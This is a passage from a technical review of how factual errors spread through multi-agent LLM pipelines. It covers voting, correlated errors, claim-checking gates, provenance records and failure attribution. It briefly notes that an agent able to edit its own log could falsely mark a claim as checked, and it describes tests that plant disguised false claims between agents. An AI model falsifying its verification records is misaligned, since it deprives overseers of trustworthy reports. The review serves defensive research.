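The calculation holds only if the agents' errors are independent. If a brief wrongly mentions 12,000 clinics, all five agents can read it perfectly and report 12,000. The vote will then be unanimous, which makes the wrong number look especially trustworthy.

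A vote can also discard a correct answer. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash found the right diagnosis in at least one run in 89% of cases, but in a majority of runs in only 74%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap was 32 percentage points. In the cases that make up these gaps, a majority vote over the model's runs would not have selected the right diagnosis.

### Models that make the same mistakes

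Even without a shared false document, errors are often not independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Extra votes add little when agents tend to make the same errors. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are independent, and 1 means that the agents are always right or wrong together. For repeated answers from a single model, the measured correlations were between 0.53 and 0.97. At 0.53, five votes are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.9. At 0.97, five votes are worth barely more than one.

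*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a similar calculation, and recommends examining the agents' reasoning instead of only counting their answers. As the number of votes from one model grows, the result settles on the answer that model gives most often, so more votes help only when that answer is correct.

Using different models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more answer choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

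Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as did models built on the same design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because any model can choose a well-written wrong option, but the effect on a vote is the same whatever the cause.

A reviewer can also miss an error that it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. When both had made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company. A reviewer from another company should help, but it is still likely to miss the mistakes that most models share.

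Another drawback of mixing models is that a simple vote gives a weak model's answer the same weight as a strong one's. On the multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues measured accuracies from 0.577 to 0.905. A vote among models with such different accuracies could be less accurate than the best model alone.

### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from voting. Its system splits a job into small steps and gives each step to five agents, which can run on different models. It groups answers that mean the same thing and picks one from the largest group. If the agents disagree too much, it adds more agents, up to 13 in total. According to the paper, errors fall from 5% of steps with one agent to 0.11% with five, and to 3.4 per million with up to 13, which is the Six Sigma target in manufacturing.

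Voting helped in two of the paper's examples. In one, the system was checking an invoice against a contract. One agent added up a column wrongly, and the other four outvoted it. In the other, the agents disagreed about how serious a security flaw was, and the split vote prompted a human to look at it.

However, an appendix explains that the error figures follow from the formula for independent errors, so they appear to be calculations rather than counts of actual mistakes. (For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1 per million, not 3.4.) Patel and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.08 between errors of models from different families. They give a formula for the effect of such a correlation:

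(1 − ρ) × (error rate if agents were independent) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

For five agents, this comes to 0.92 × 0.116% + 0.08 × 5%, or about 0.5%. For 13 agents, the first term almost disappears, but the second remains at 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Under the paper's formula, 13 agents would reach 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation were below about 0.00005, yet the paper describes the system as robust to moderate correlation.

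The number of contested votes also suggests that the errors were not independent. About 11% of steps had a contested vote, such as three against two. If each agent erred independently 5% of the time, two or more of the five would be wrong in only 2.3% of steps. The errors probably clustered on harder steps, although the system may also have counted some equivalent answers as different.

The correlation formula is pessimistic in assuming that a shared error affects every agent. A fall from 5% to 0.5% would still be a large improvement, so voting between different models looks worthwhile for steps such as adding up a column. Patel and colleagues accept that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share, yet their system passes each winning answer to later steps as a "verified" fact.

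### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence for voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, because they ran the whole task and checked the result. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

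Each move was a separate task. An agent received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the new position. The software collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If an agent is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

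If agents make one error in 1,000 replies and k, the required lead, is three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. Over the puzzle's roughly one million moves, that gives about a 99.9% chance of success. Without voting, the agents would make about 1,000 errors.

The errors in MAKER weren't completely independent. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding replies that were very long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

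MAKER is good evidence that voting can stop errors from accumulating in a very long chain, even with a small model (GPT-4.1-mini). But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers supplied the strategy and every move had a single right answer that followed from the prompt. They describe this as a test of carrying out a plan, not devising one. They also avoided human-style roles and gave each agent one tiny task.

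Each agent still had to trust the position it received. If agents had earlier voted for a position with a disk on the wrong peg, later agents could have followed the strategy perfectly from that position, just as five careful agents would copy 12,000 from the brief.

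## Checking claims against the source at each handoff

In the product page example, a gate between the manager and the designer could stop the error by comparing the brief with the fact sheet.

### The procedure

Suppose that, according to the fact sheet, 1,200 clinics use the software this year and 600 used it last year. The manager writes in the brief, "Our software serves 12,000 clinics, twice as many as last year, and cuts missed appointments by 30%." The checker splits this sentence into single claims, looks for the relevant passage in the fact sheet for each one, labels the claim, and acts on the label.

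| Claim | Fact sheet | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 clinics use the software | 1,200 clinics | Contradicted | Correct to 1,200 |
| The number of clinics doubled in a year | 600 last year, 1,200 this year | Supported | Pass |
| The software cuts missed appointments by 30% | Nothing on this | Not found | Block until someone supplies a source |

Without the split, the checker would have to give one verdict on a sentence that is partly wrong, partly right and partly unsourced. But a claim can lose its meaning outside its sentence, so each claim needs to keep its subject, date, unit and any hedge. Giving the checker the surrounding text as well can make its verdicts worse. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested models on 1,913 claims from AI answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All four open models scored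 lower when they also saw the question and the full answer.

The checker must receive the output, the original source and a rule for which source counts, such as "use the fact sheet the client approved in May". The manager's summary can't replace the fact sheet, because it may contain the same error as the output.

The software also has to enforce the check, or the next agent can ignore it, as the release engineer ignored the security agent's "BLOCK". It has to hold the handoff until the checker has finished. The designer should then receive only the corrected brief, because a brief with a warning attached would still contain the number 12,000.

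### Matching, recalculating and judging

The simplest checker is a program that searches the source for each number in the output. It would catch the claim of 12,000 clinics because that number isn't in the fact sheet, but it would miss a number from the source that the output attributes to the wrong party.

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares in the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. It answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is only one firm's holding. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

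Zhu and colleagues tested three agents on 540 questions about US company filings. They checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right organisation, measure, period, unit and scope. Depending on the agent, 68% to 82% of failing claims had the right number with the wrong meaning. This broad definition includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and without those cases the share was 54% to 72%. The questions contained deliberate traps, and only 5% to 15% of all scored claims had this kind of error. Still, on questions about groups like Point72, about 91% of claims passed the number check but fewer than half passed the check on meaning.

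Matching also fails on figures that the source doesn't print, such as the 8.3% rise in Boeing's costs, but a program can recalculate these. The checker in *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) picks the formula a claim implies from a library of 47, fetches the inputs from the source's tables and accepts a result within 0.5%. It scored 90.2% on F1, which is high only when a checker finds most of what it is looking for and raises few false alarms.

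Recalculating a figure can miss an error when the arithmetic is right but the inputs are wrong. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say how significant one division was to the machinery maker Caterpillar. The agent calculated the division's revenue as a share of the company's total revenue and got 19.1%, but it should have used the revenue of the reportable segments as the total, which gives 17.5%. A program that repeats the agent's calculation will also get 19.1% and miss the error. The checker in *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) avoids this by working out the calculation independently of the claim, from the question, the filing or a documented definition.

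Guan and colleagues classified 190 wrong answers by financial agents. They attributed 76% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 17% to a wrong definition or method, and only 1% to arithmetic. These shares are rough because a single model call assigned each category and no human confirmed it, but they suggest that redoing an agent's arithmetic would catch very few of its errors.

Many claims contain no number, and checking them usually requires a language model. In one test item, a report said that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. A program that looks for shared words would find many and miss the contradiction, which a model can recognise. Models are less reliable when a claim is nearly right, for example when it credits a real discovery to the wrong organisation.

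### How accurately models judge support

The Taylor series item comes from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* by Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026). They generated a long report with citations on 25 topics, from black holes to beekeeping, and inserted 19 kinds of error into about 60% of the claims. Eight models then judged whether the cited page supported each of 624 claims. Six models had proposed the correct labels, and a human reviewed all of them.

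On average, the judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits, including wrong attributions and partial truths, and nearly all of the claims that were the opposite of the truth. Their more common mistake was to reject claims that the page supported, which they did 18% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. F1 scores for recognising supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to show that any model was best.

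Those rejection rates would be a serious problem in ordinary work, because most claims in a decent report have support, while only 18% of the test claims did. Suppose a report has 1,000 claims and the sources support 950 of them. A judge that catches 90% of the other 50 finds 45 errors. At the measured rates, it also rejects between 174 and 447 supported claims, or roughly four to ten false alarms for every error it finds. Real citations may be easier to judge than the test claims, which all came from one deliberately difficult document.

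Leung and colleagues gave each judge the cited page. Often the checker has to find the passage first, and finding it can matter more than the quality of the model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) kept the model (Claude Opus 4.8) and the prompt constant and changed only the evidence.

| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy on 63 general claims | Accuracy on 55 climate claims |
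|---|---|---|
| The right passages | 87.3% | 70.9% |
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages found by a simple keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Poorly chosen evidence was worse than none, though the samples are small and better search methods exist. The model's 81% without evidence also shows how much it could do from memory. Niwa and colleagues likewise found that scores fell when models had to locate the relevant content in longer sources or in several of them. Checking claims at a gate is therefore much easier with a one-page fact sheet than with a folder of reports, unless the agents have recorded where each claim came from.

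One simple way to improve the judge is to include worked examples in its prompt. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 12 general models and one specialised fact-checking model on examples from 14 collections. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the results significantly.

### FinVerify

Guan and colleagues combined models and programs in a checker called FinVerify. A model reads the question, the evidence and the agent's work, and records each number with its period, its unit and an exact quotation. A program discards any quotation that does not appear in the evidence. Fixed rules then determine which checks apply, such as whether two figures cover the same period. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains.

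Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on 357 answers by financial agents, of which 190 were wrong. FinVerify accepted 21 of the wrong answers, compared with 120 for a model judge. But it also rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers, compared with 12 for the judge, and accepted only 69 of them. It abstained on 67 answers in all. The comparison favours FinVerify somewhat, because it could read filing tables that the judge could not, and because Guan and colleagues had designed its checks around the errors in these same answers.

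The results were much better when the source was structured data. On 600 questions about subtotals in company accounts, FinVerify had access to figures that companies had filed with machine-readable labels for item, period and unit. It rejected 94 of 96 wrong numbers, accepted one and abstained on one. It rejected only 17 correct answers, while the model judge, which didn't have the full filings, rejected 247.

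### VERIMAP's checks on each subtask

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERIMAP, a system that checks work after every subtask, whereas FinVerify examines finished answers. A planner agent divides the job and writes the tests for each part in advance. Some tests are short Python programs that check, for example, the format or value of an output. Others are plain-language criteria for a model to apply. If any test fails, the subtask fails, and the next agent does not receive the result.

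VERIMAP solved 41.2% of olympiad mathematics problems. A team whose verifier checked work only against the subtask's instructions solved 29.0%, and the same kind of team without a verifier solved 21.4%. GPT-4.1 did the planning and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the work.

The planner's tests added little or made results worse on the task most relevant to factual fidelity, which was answering questions from a collection of articles.

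| Planner | No verifier | General verifier | VERIMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| o3 | 52.0% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2% | 79.0% | 64.6% |

A likely reason is that the general verifier could search the articles itself, while the model applying VERIMAP's plain-language tests received only the test and the worker's output. A planner can also require an answer to include a date without knowing which date is right. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that writing a good plan may be harder than answering when a model is already good at the task. If access to the articles is the reason, though, VERIMAP's design could still work for facts, provided its verifier could open the source.

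### Citation agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides up a question, several subagents search for information, and the lead agent writes a report from their findings. A dedicated "CitationAgent" then receives the report and the documents and finds the specific passages to cite.

This agent works once, after the report is complete. Under its published prompt, it must add citations and change nothing else, and its output will be rejected if the text differs from the original by even a space. This protects the report from accidental rewriting, but it also prevents the agent from correcting a false claim. At most, the agent can leave the claim uncited, and because it is also instructed not to cite common knowledge, a reader can't be sure what a missing citation means.

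According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Anthropic had a model score the system's outputs for factual accuracy and source quality. Anthropic used these scores to evaluate the system, not to check claims before one agent passed them to another.

Developers can also get citations from Claude directly. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software splits documents into sentences and returns the exact passages behind each statement, with their positions. *Citations* warns that when Claude extracts a list of values, the software doesn't guarantee a citation for each one, and tells developers to check for missing citations in their own code. That code could block any value without a citation, but a further check would still have to establish whether each cited passage supports its value.

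### How many false claims a gate fixes

A gate fixes a false claim only if it examines the claim, detects the error and gets the right value into the text. Suppose it examines 90% of claims, detects 75% of the false ones among them, and corrects 67% of those it detects. The share of all false claims that it fixes is:

0.90 × 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45, or 45%

Out of 100 false claims, the gate never examines 10, examines and misses about 22, catches but fails to correct another 22, and fixes 45. The detection and correction rates are close to those in Singh and Pawar's gate test, but the 90% examination rate is an assumption.

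The three rates multiply, so raising any one of them by a tenth of its value raises the result by a tenth. The rates differ in how much they can still improve.

| Change | False claims fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Examine every claim | 50% |
| Detect every false claim examined | 60% |
| Correct every false claim detected | 68% |

Correction is probably also the easiest to improve, at least for figures. A checker that finds a contradiction already has the right value, so a program can write it into the text instead of asking the next agent to do so, though Singh and Pawar did not test this. Better detection usually requires better search, a better judge or better-organised sources. Examining more claims takes little effort when a program does the matching, but here it adds only five points.

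Automatically replacing a wrong figure can't repair an explanation that an agent has already built on it. When the label is "not found", the gate has no value to insert, but it can still delete the claim, which would leave a gap in the report but no false statement.

### Cost, false alarms and retries

Number matching is fast. Singh and Pawar's three gates added about 0.9 seconds in total to a process in which each agent took three to five seconds. A model judge needs one call per claim unless it checks several at once, so a long report may require hundreds of calls. Cost per decision varied 49-fold across the eight judges Leung and colleagues tested, and the expensive ones were not consistently more accurate. It makes sense to run programs on every claim they can handle and use a model for the rest.

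False alarms can be a bigger problem than the effort of checking, especially if the gate rewrites whatever it rejects. By the formula for reviewers in the previous section, a gate that repairs 45% of errors in a text where 10% of claims are false introduces more errors than it fixes if it spoils more than 5% of the correct claims. The judge with the fewest false alarms in Leung and colleagues' test rejected 18% of good citations. A gate that rejected correct claims at that rate would make the text worse if it replaced a little over a quarter of them with wrong ones.

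Checking programs also raise false alarms. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of mistake in the program that scored their agents, such as misreading periods written in words. Fixing these mistakes raised Claude's pass rate on the meaning of its numbers from 70.8% to 93.8% with no change to Claude's answers, so the program had caused most of the apparent errors.

One remedy is therefore to test the checker on claims with known answers before letting it block anything. Another is to limit which checks can reject an answer. In FinVerify, only a fixed rule can do so, and an objection from a less certain method, such as a trained model, counts as an abstention.

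A gate that sends work back can also start an endless loop in which the agent rewords a claim and the gate rejects it again. This is most likely when the source contains nothing on the subject, because no rewording will help. VERIMAP allows three attempts at a subtask, then has the planner write a new plan, and reports failure after five rounds of planning. It also returns the reason for each rejection so that the agent can use it when revising. Even so, an agent may get a claim past the gate by making it vaguer, for instance by changing "12,000 clinics" to "many clinics". The new claim is true but less useful than the figure of 1,200 in the fact sheet.

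### When the source is wrong or silent

A gate checks only whether a claim matches its source. If the fact sheet listed 12,000 when the true figure was 1,200, the gate would approve 12,000 and wrongly correct an agent that had written 1,200. To catch an error in the source, the gate needs a second source that does not derive from the first, and a rule for when the two disagree, which will often be to stop and ask a person.

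Sources can also be out of date or follow unstated rules. Zhu and colleagues had to allow for a change in the reports that US investment managers file, which gave values in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars afterwards. A checker without this rule could approve a figure that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Some filings also replace earlier ones, while others only add to them. Someone who knows the documents has to give the checker these rules.

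When a checker finds nothing about a claim in the source, its search may have missed the passage. In a trial of FinGround with analysts, the checker missed 27 false claims, about 15 of which were calculations whose inputs lay outside the text it had retrieved. A wider search is therefore a reasonable first response to "not found".

If that finds nothing, what the gate should do depends on the job. For a website whose wording the client has approved, it should block the claim. In a general briefing, it could let the claim through with a visible note that no source supports it, as long as later agents can't remove the note. Some cases will need a person either way. FinVerify abstained on nearly a fifth of the financial agents' answers, so a team using such a gate has to decide in advance who will review the answers it abstains on.

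## Recording where each claim came from

A gate has less searching to do if each claim comes with a provenance record, a note of where it came from. The record lists the source passage, which agent wrote the claim and when, how the agent used the source (for example, by copying it or calculating from it), the earlier claims that the claim depends on, and the result of any check.

### A figure and a percentage

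Suppose the fact sheet for the clinic software also gives the total number of clinics in the country, 40,000. The manager copies this number correctly into the brief but again writes 12,000 instead of 1,200 for the clinics that use the software. The designer divides 12,000 by 40,000 and puts 30% on the page.

| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 12,000 clinics use the software | The country has 40,000 clinics | 30% of the country's clinics use the software |
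| Source passage | Fact sheet, line 3 | Fact sheet, line 7 | None |
| Agent | Manager | Manager | Designer |
| Time | 10:02 | 10:02 | 10:15 |
| Transformation | Copied | Copied | A divided by B |
| Depends on | No other claim | No other claim | A and B |
| Checked | No | No | No |

At 10:40 a checker opens line 3 of the fact sheet, finds 1,200 and corrects record A. The software then looks for records that depend on A, finds C and marks it as out of date. C includes its formula, so a program can recalculate the percentage, which comes to 3%. If the designer had also written the headline "Nearly a third of all clinics use our software" and given it a record that depends on C, the software would flag the headline too, but an agent or a person would have to rewrite it.

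This works even if the number 12,000 appears nowhere on the page, but only if the recorded dependencies are complete. If the designer leaves A out of record C, the correction stops at A and the page still shows 30%.

### Whether agents keep the record intact

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested the effect of attaching a record to a claim. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each one along a chain of five agents, asking every agent for a "concise verified summary". In one version, the agents received only text. In the other, they also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return these with the claim.

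When agents passed along only text, 62.7% of claims kept their original meaning after five agents running on the same model, and 31.3% did after five agents running on different models. When they also passed along a record of where each claim came from, the shares were 97.0% and 95.7%, and the agents added far fewer unsupported details.

The record may not explain all of the improvement, because Cao and Dou did not test the parts of their design separately. Agents in the second version had to put the claim in its own field on a form, which probably encouraged them to copy it. The models were also small, with four to eight billion parameters.

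The agents did not always return the record intact. In the chains that used one model throughout, between 84% and 94% of outputs at each stage had complete and correct records. In the mixed chain, the figure for the agent running on Mistral was only 64.6%. It therefore seems safer for the software to fill in whatever it can observe, such as the agent, the time and the documents in its context, and to ask the agent only for the rest.

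Cao and Dou's system does not verify or block claims, so it preserves false claims as well as true ones. But it lets the next agent see when a claim has no support. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that in ordinary text, words that mark a claim as uncertain tend to disappear within a few handoffs.

### The lineage graph

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy for error cascades that combines provenance records with a gate. Their software intercepts each message between agents before delivery. It keeps a lineage graph, which records each claim's source and time, and which other claims it supports or contradicts.

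A language model first splits the message into single claims. A smaller model then compares each claim with those that the graph lists as confirmed, and gives it one of three labels:

- Green means that the confirmed claims imply it. The software releases it and records it as confirmed.
- Red means that it contradicts a confirmed claim. The software blocks it.
- Yellow means neither. If the graph contained nothing about the number of clinics, 12,000 would be yellow.

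The developer chooses one of three policies for yellow claims. Under the Speed policy, the software tags them as uncertain and passes them on, but does not add them to the confirmed claims. Under the Balanced policy, it looks up evidence for yellow claims that come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make final decisions, and handles the rest as it would under Speed. Under the Strict policy, it looks up evidence for all yellow claims. A model judges the evidence, and the claim turns green or red, or stays yellow.

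If a message contains any red claim, the software holds back the whole message. It returns the rejected claims to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. Xie and colleagues call this step rollback. To prevent an endless loop, the software allows a fixed number of retries. After the last one, it cuts any claims that are still red, and tags any that are still yellow as high-risk before forwarding them.

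Xie and colleagues tested the layer on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by planting a false claim in a message. Some claims were plainly worded, and others were disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. The comparison included agents that reviewed their own output, a guardrail called AGrail that checks whole messages, and a control-flow guard that checks only whether messages take permitted routes. Resource use is given in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and seconds per usable run.

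| Defence | Final product avoided the false claim | Final product was also usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

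AGrail and the control-flow guard kept the claim out of most final products but rarely left a usable product. The lineage graph kept the claim out and left the product usable.

Xie and colleagues report preventing final infection in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is the weakest policy's average, and some settings fell below it. On LangGraph, when the false claim was presented as company policy, Speed kept it out of only 58.3% of final products. The averages also include the plainly worded claims, which rarely spread even without a defence. Without those claims, the average is about 86% for Speed, 93% for Strict and 6% for self-review, so the advantage over self-review is larger than in the table.

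Strict gave five percentage points more protection than Speed but used 2.7 times as many tokens. Most of the protection therefore came from blocking contradictions and tagging uncertain claims, without looking up evidence for the uncertain ones. In a separate test under the Strict policy, removing the power to block cut the share of clean final products to 3.1%, close to the 2.2% with no defence.

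The weak point of this design is its list of confirmed claims. If a false claim gets onto the list, statements that follow from it turn green, and a later correction turns red because it contradicts the list. Xie and colleagues also built the knowledge base that their software searched for evidence. A company would have to supply its own knowledge base, and the protection would depend on its quality.

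### Provenance standards and monitoring tools

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general standard for provenance, in 2013. Its three basic categories are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible). In the clinic example, the fact sheet and the brief are entities, writing the brief is an activity, and the manager is an agent. Links record that the activity used the fact sheet and generated the brief, and that the manager carried out the activity.

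*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents. It adds categories for prompts, responses, tool runs and model calls, with each model's name, provider and temperature. A developer marks each tool with a line of code and sends model calls through a wrapper, and the software records the tool runs and model calls automatically.

At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an agent chooses a metal 3D printer's settings for each layer partly from its earlier choices. Researchers used a workflow that imitates this process to show how a user could trace a faulty decision back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, or forward to the later layers it affected. They did not measure how often such a search finds the real cause.

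PROV-AGENT records whole prompts, responses and data objects. For the clinic page, it could show that the manager had the fact sheet when it wrote the brief, but not that the figure 12,000 was supposed to come from line 3. Finding that link would require records for individual claims.

Monitoring tools can record a lot about a run without recording where each claim came from. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that logs when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and tool use, running times, token counts and the text of the agents' output. A neural network learns what normal runs look like and raises an alarm when a run differs too much. One agent then classifies the problem, and another looks for the first agent responsible.

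Solomon and colleagues say that LumiMAS does not focus on missing or incorrect verification. A manager that misreads 1,200 as 12,000 takes the normal time and writes a normal brief, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

Logs can also be altered. An agent that can edit its own record could mark a claim as checked when it was not. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported records that reveal tampering. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain of provenance.

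### Finding the agent that made the error

Without a record of where each claim came from, someone has to work out from the logs where an error began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed tasks from 127 agent systems. For each task, three experts marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

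Results have improved since. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four candidate steps, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Using GPT-4o, the method found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of the shorter logs and 32.8% of the longer ones. A model given the whole log at once found it in 15.9% and 5.2%.

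Liao and colleagues' method has to infer from the text which step used which information. Provenance records would already contain those links, which should make the source of an error easier to find, although Liao and colleagues did not test this. There is some evidence that fuller records help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% in an earlier benchmark, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), when the logs included what each agent had received as well as what it wrote. That benchmark also shows that people find it hard to trace errors, since its annotators agreed less about which step was at fault than about which agent was.

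Newer models do better even when simply asked to find the faulty step. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on shorter Who&When logs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on longer ones, at 39.3%. These percentages imply test sets of only about 63 and 28 runs, smaller than those Liao and colleagues used, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

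*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the benchmark closest to factual errors, because it includes only runs that ended with a plausible answer. It contains 693 runs, of which 443 have a hallucination that led to a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 13 models at finding the responsible step, with an accuracy of 41.1%. Its accuracy was 64.4% for reasoning errors but 14.6% for tool-use errors. GPT-5 did worse on longer runs, finding the responsible step in 40.3% of runs of up to five steps but 23.9% of runs of 11 or more. The benchmark excludes runs on which four models all agreed, so its cases are harder than average.

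In practice, someone also has to notice the error. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time when classifying whether runs in AgentHallu contained a hallucination, compared with 64% for always answering yes.

### A link is not proof of support

The main objection to provenance records is that they show a claim's stated source, not whether that source supports it. Record A pointed to the correct line of the fact sheet, but its claim was still wrong by a factor of ten. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish information that influenced an agent from evidence that supports its conclusion. For example, a false memory can cause a decision without being evidence for it.

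Research agents attach citations to their reports, so researchers can check whether the sources support the claims. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the top-ranked open-source systems. Among claims that needed a citation, the share that the cited sources supported, called citation recall, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

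A true claim counts as an error if its citation is missing, so low recall does not mean that all the other claims were false. To separate these cases, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with what that agent had received. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95% were hallucinations. Its main agent often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of a source document.

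Most of AI-Q's errors (84.7%) began with the main agent that wrote the report. Others began at earlier steps, including some that one agent invented and later agents passed on unchanged. A citation can therefore accompany an error through the whole cascade. The model's judgments about these errors matched those of human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the samples, while AI-Q's researcher, which combines several documents, did so in 70.8%. A record of which agents handled a claim could take these differences into account. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes grading the agents that pass a claim along, an idea from the Islamic study of hadith, which assesses the people who transmitted a saying. A claim would be only as trustworthy as the least reliable agent in its chain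 unless something else corroborated it, and an agent with a good grade could still be wrong about a particular claim.

Telling an agent not to use information without a citation may improve its citations a little. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's main agent this instruction, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on a set of 50 questions. The standard errors were three to four points, so some of that gain could be chance.

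Commercial systems have scored higher on a different measure, the share of their citations that support their claims, which does not penalise uncited claims. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), rates on a 2025 benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, with tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system reached 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

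The links are still worth recording despite these errors, but they need to be checked. With record A, a checker can go straight to line 3 and find 1,200. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a way to automate this for research reports, in which a program extracts each claim with its citation, fetches the cited page and has evaluators score the pair. The "checked" field should change only after a comparison of this kind, because an agent can fill in "source passage" without reading the source properly.

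Some conclusions are harder to check this way because no single passage contains them. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that analyses data, searches the scientific literature and writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind an analysis. Scientists judged 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
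| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

About a fifth of the statements were therefore wrong even though all of them had citations. This is only indirect evidence for the objection, because the scientists did not see the cited papers or code. They judged whether each statement was true, not whether its citation supported it. A statement could have been judged wrong because the paper it cited was wrong. The percentages also imply that there were only 19 synthesis statements, 11 of them accurate.

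The lower score for synthesis still fits the limits of a provenance record. When a statement combines an analysis with a paper, the record can link to both, and both can be correct, but a checker would then have to judge whether together they justify the conclusion.

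## Comparing the finished work with its source

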